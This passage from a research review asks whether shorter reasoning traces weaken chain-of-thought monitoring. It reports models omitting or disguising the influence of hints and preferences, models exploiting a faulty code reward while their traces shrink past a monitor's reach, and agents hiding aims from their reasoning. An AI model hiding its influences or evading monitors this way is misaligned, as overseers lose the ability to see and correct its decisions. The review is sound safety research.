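The short traces hid the influence in two ways. With the tightest budget, Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the remark about the colleagues. Among responses that gave the suggested answer, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the remark in 40%, compared with 6% for the original model. Qwen3-4B more often kept the remark but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached on medical grounds, so a reader would have no reason to think that the remark had decided the answer. The share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%.

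The absolute length of a model's traces predicted these losses poorly. At 512 tokens, the trained Olmo model wrote longer traces than a version of Qwen3-8B trained by a different method, but it scored 0.49 and the Qwen model scored 0.83. Losses were larger in models whose traces had shortened more from their length before training.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured how well a model's trace helps other models predict its answers to similar questions. This benefit fell in 11 of 15 settings, but mostly because the trained models had become less consistent. For example, an Olmo model with a 1,000-token budget still named glucose as the main sign of diabetes, but its answers followed glucose levels less reliably. A lower faithfulness score after shortening therefore does not prove that the trace has lost steps.

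Effort settings change trace length without any retraining. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave models information about a user's preferences, either in the user's message or through a tool such as an email search. They then measured how often an answer followed the preference without the trace recording a decision to do so:

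unrecorded influence = F · (1 − R)

F is the share of answers that follow the preference, and R is the share of those answers whose traces record the decision. If half the answers follow the preference and 40% of their traces record the decision, the unrecorded influence is 0.5 · 0.6, or 30% of all answers.

Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from medium to high made its traces about six times as long and lowered its unrecorded influence by 5 to 12 percentage points. The model followed the preference about as often as before, but admissions of this appeared more often in its traces. Gema and colleagues caution that a longer trace also gives the grader more text in which to find an admission, and that the admissions may be formulaic.

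Other models responded less. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change, and another large open model, Inkling, improved in only one of four conditions. Their effort settings changed trace length much less, by at most 1.5 and 2.7 times respectively, so a wider range of lengths might have had more effect. At their lower settings, both wrote shorter traces than gpt-oss-120b at high effort and still had less unrecorded influence. A supervisor therefore can't use trace length to judge which of two models has less unrecorded influence, even though more reasoning can make a single model's influences easier to detect.

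### Idle text or needed steps

One view is that shorter traces leave out only text that doesn't contribute to the answer. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) reports that removing or compressing correct but unhelpful steps cut token use by 31% to 53% on arithmetic, common-sense and science questions, with similar accuracy. Training can have the same effect. In *ExpThink* (2026), a model rewarded for brevity used "Wait" 86% less often, and its accuracy rose slightly.

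Long traces can also make supervision harder. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that wordy traces tire human readers and hinder weaker models that check stronger ones. Extra text can also make a model less accurate. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), Hakim asked large models for brief replies on problems where smaller models had done better, and the large models' accuracy rose by 26 points. Some of that gain may come from choosing problems that the large models had got wrong. Brevity also did not close the gap with smaller models on questions about a passage of text, which Hakim thinks require connecting information from several sentences.

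The best evidence for the opposing view, that short traces lose steps a supervisor needs, comes from difficult tasks. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) reports that most models failed on hard programming tasks when their reasoning was cut by only 10%, though two models tolerated cuts of 20% to 40%. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models learned to exploit a faulty reward for writing code. A monitor caught them when the trace included a draft of the solution, but in some training runs the trace shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which gave the monitor nothing to judge.

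Agents that take many actions may have more trouble keeping a hidden aim out of their reasoning. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports that a monitor generally detected more in longer runs, although longer runs may also involve different tasks.

The two views partly rely on different tests. Studies that find unnecessary text usually check whether the answer stays right without it, but a supervisor may need a sentence that the model doesn't. In the medical questions, a model can choose the wrong drug without writing that most colleagues prefer it. That sentence is unnecessary if only accuracy is tested, but a supervisor could learn from it why the model chose the drug.
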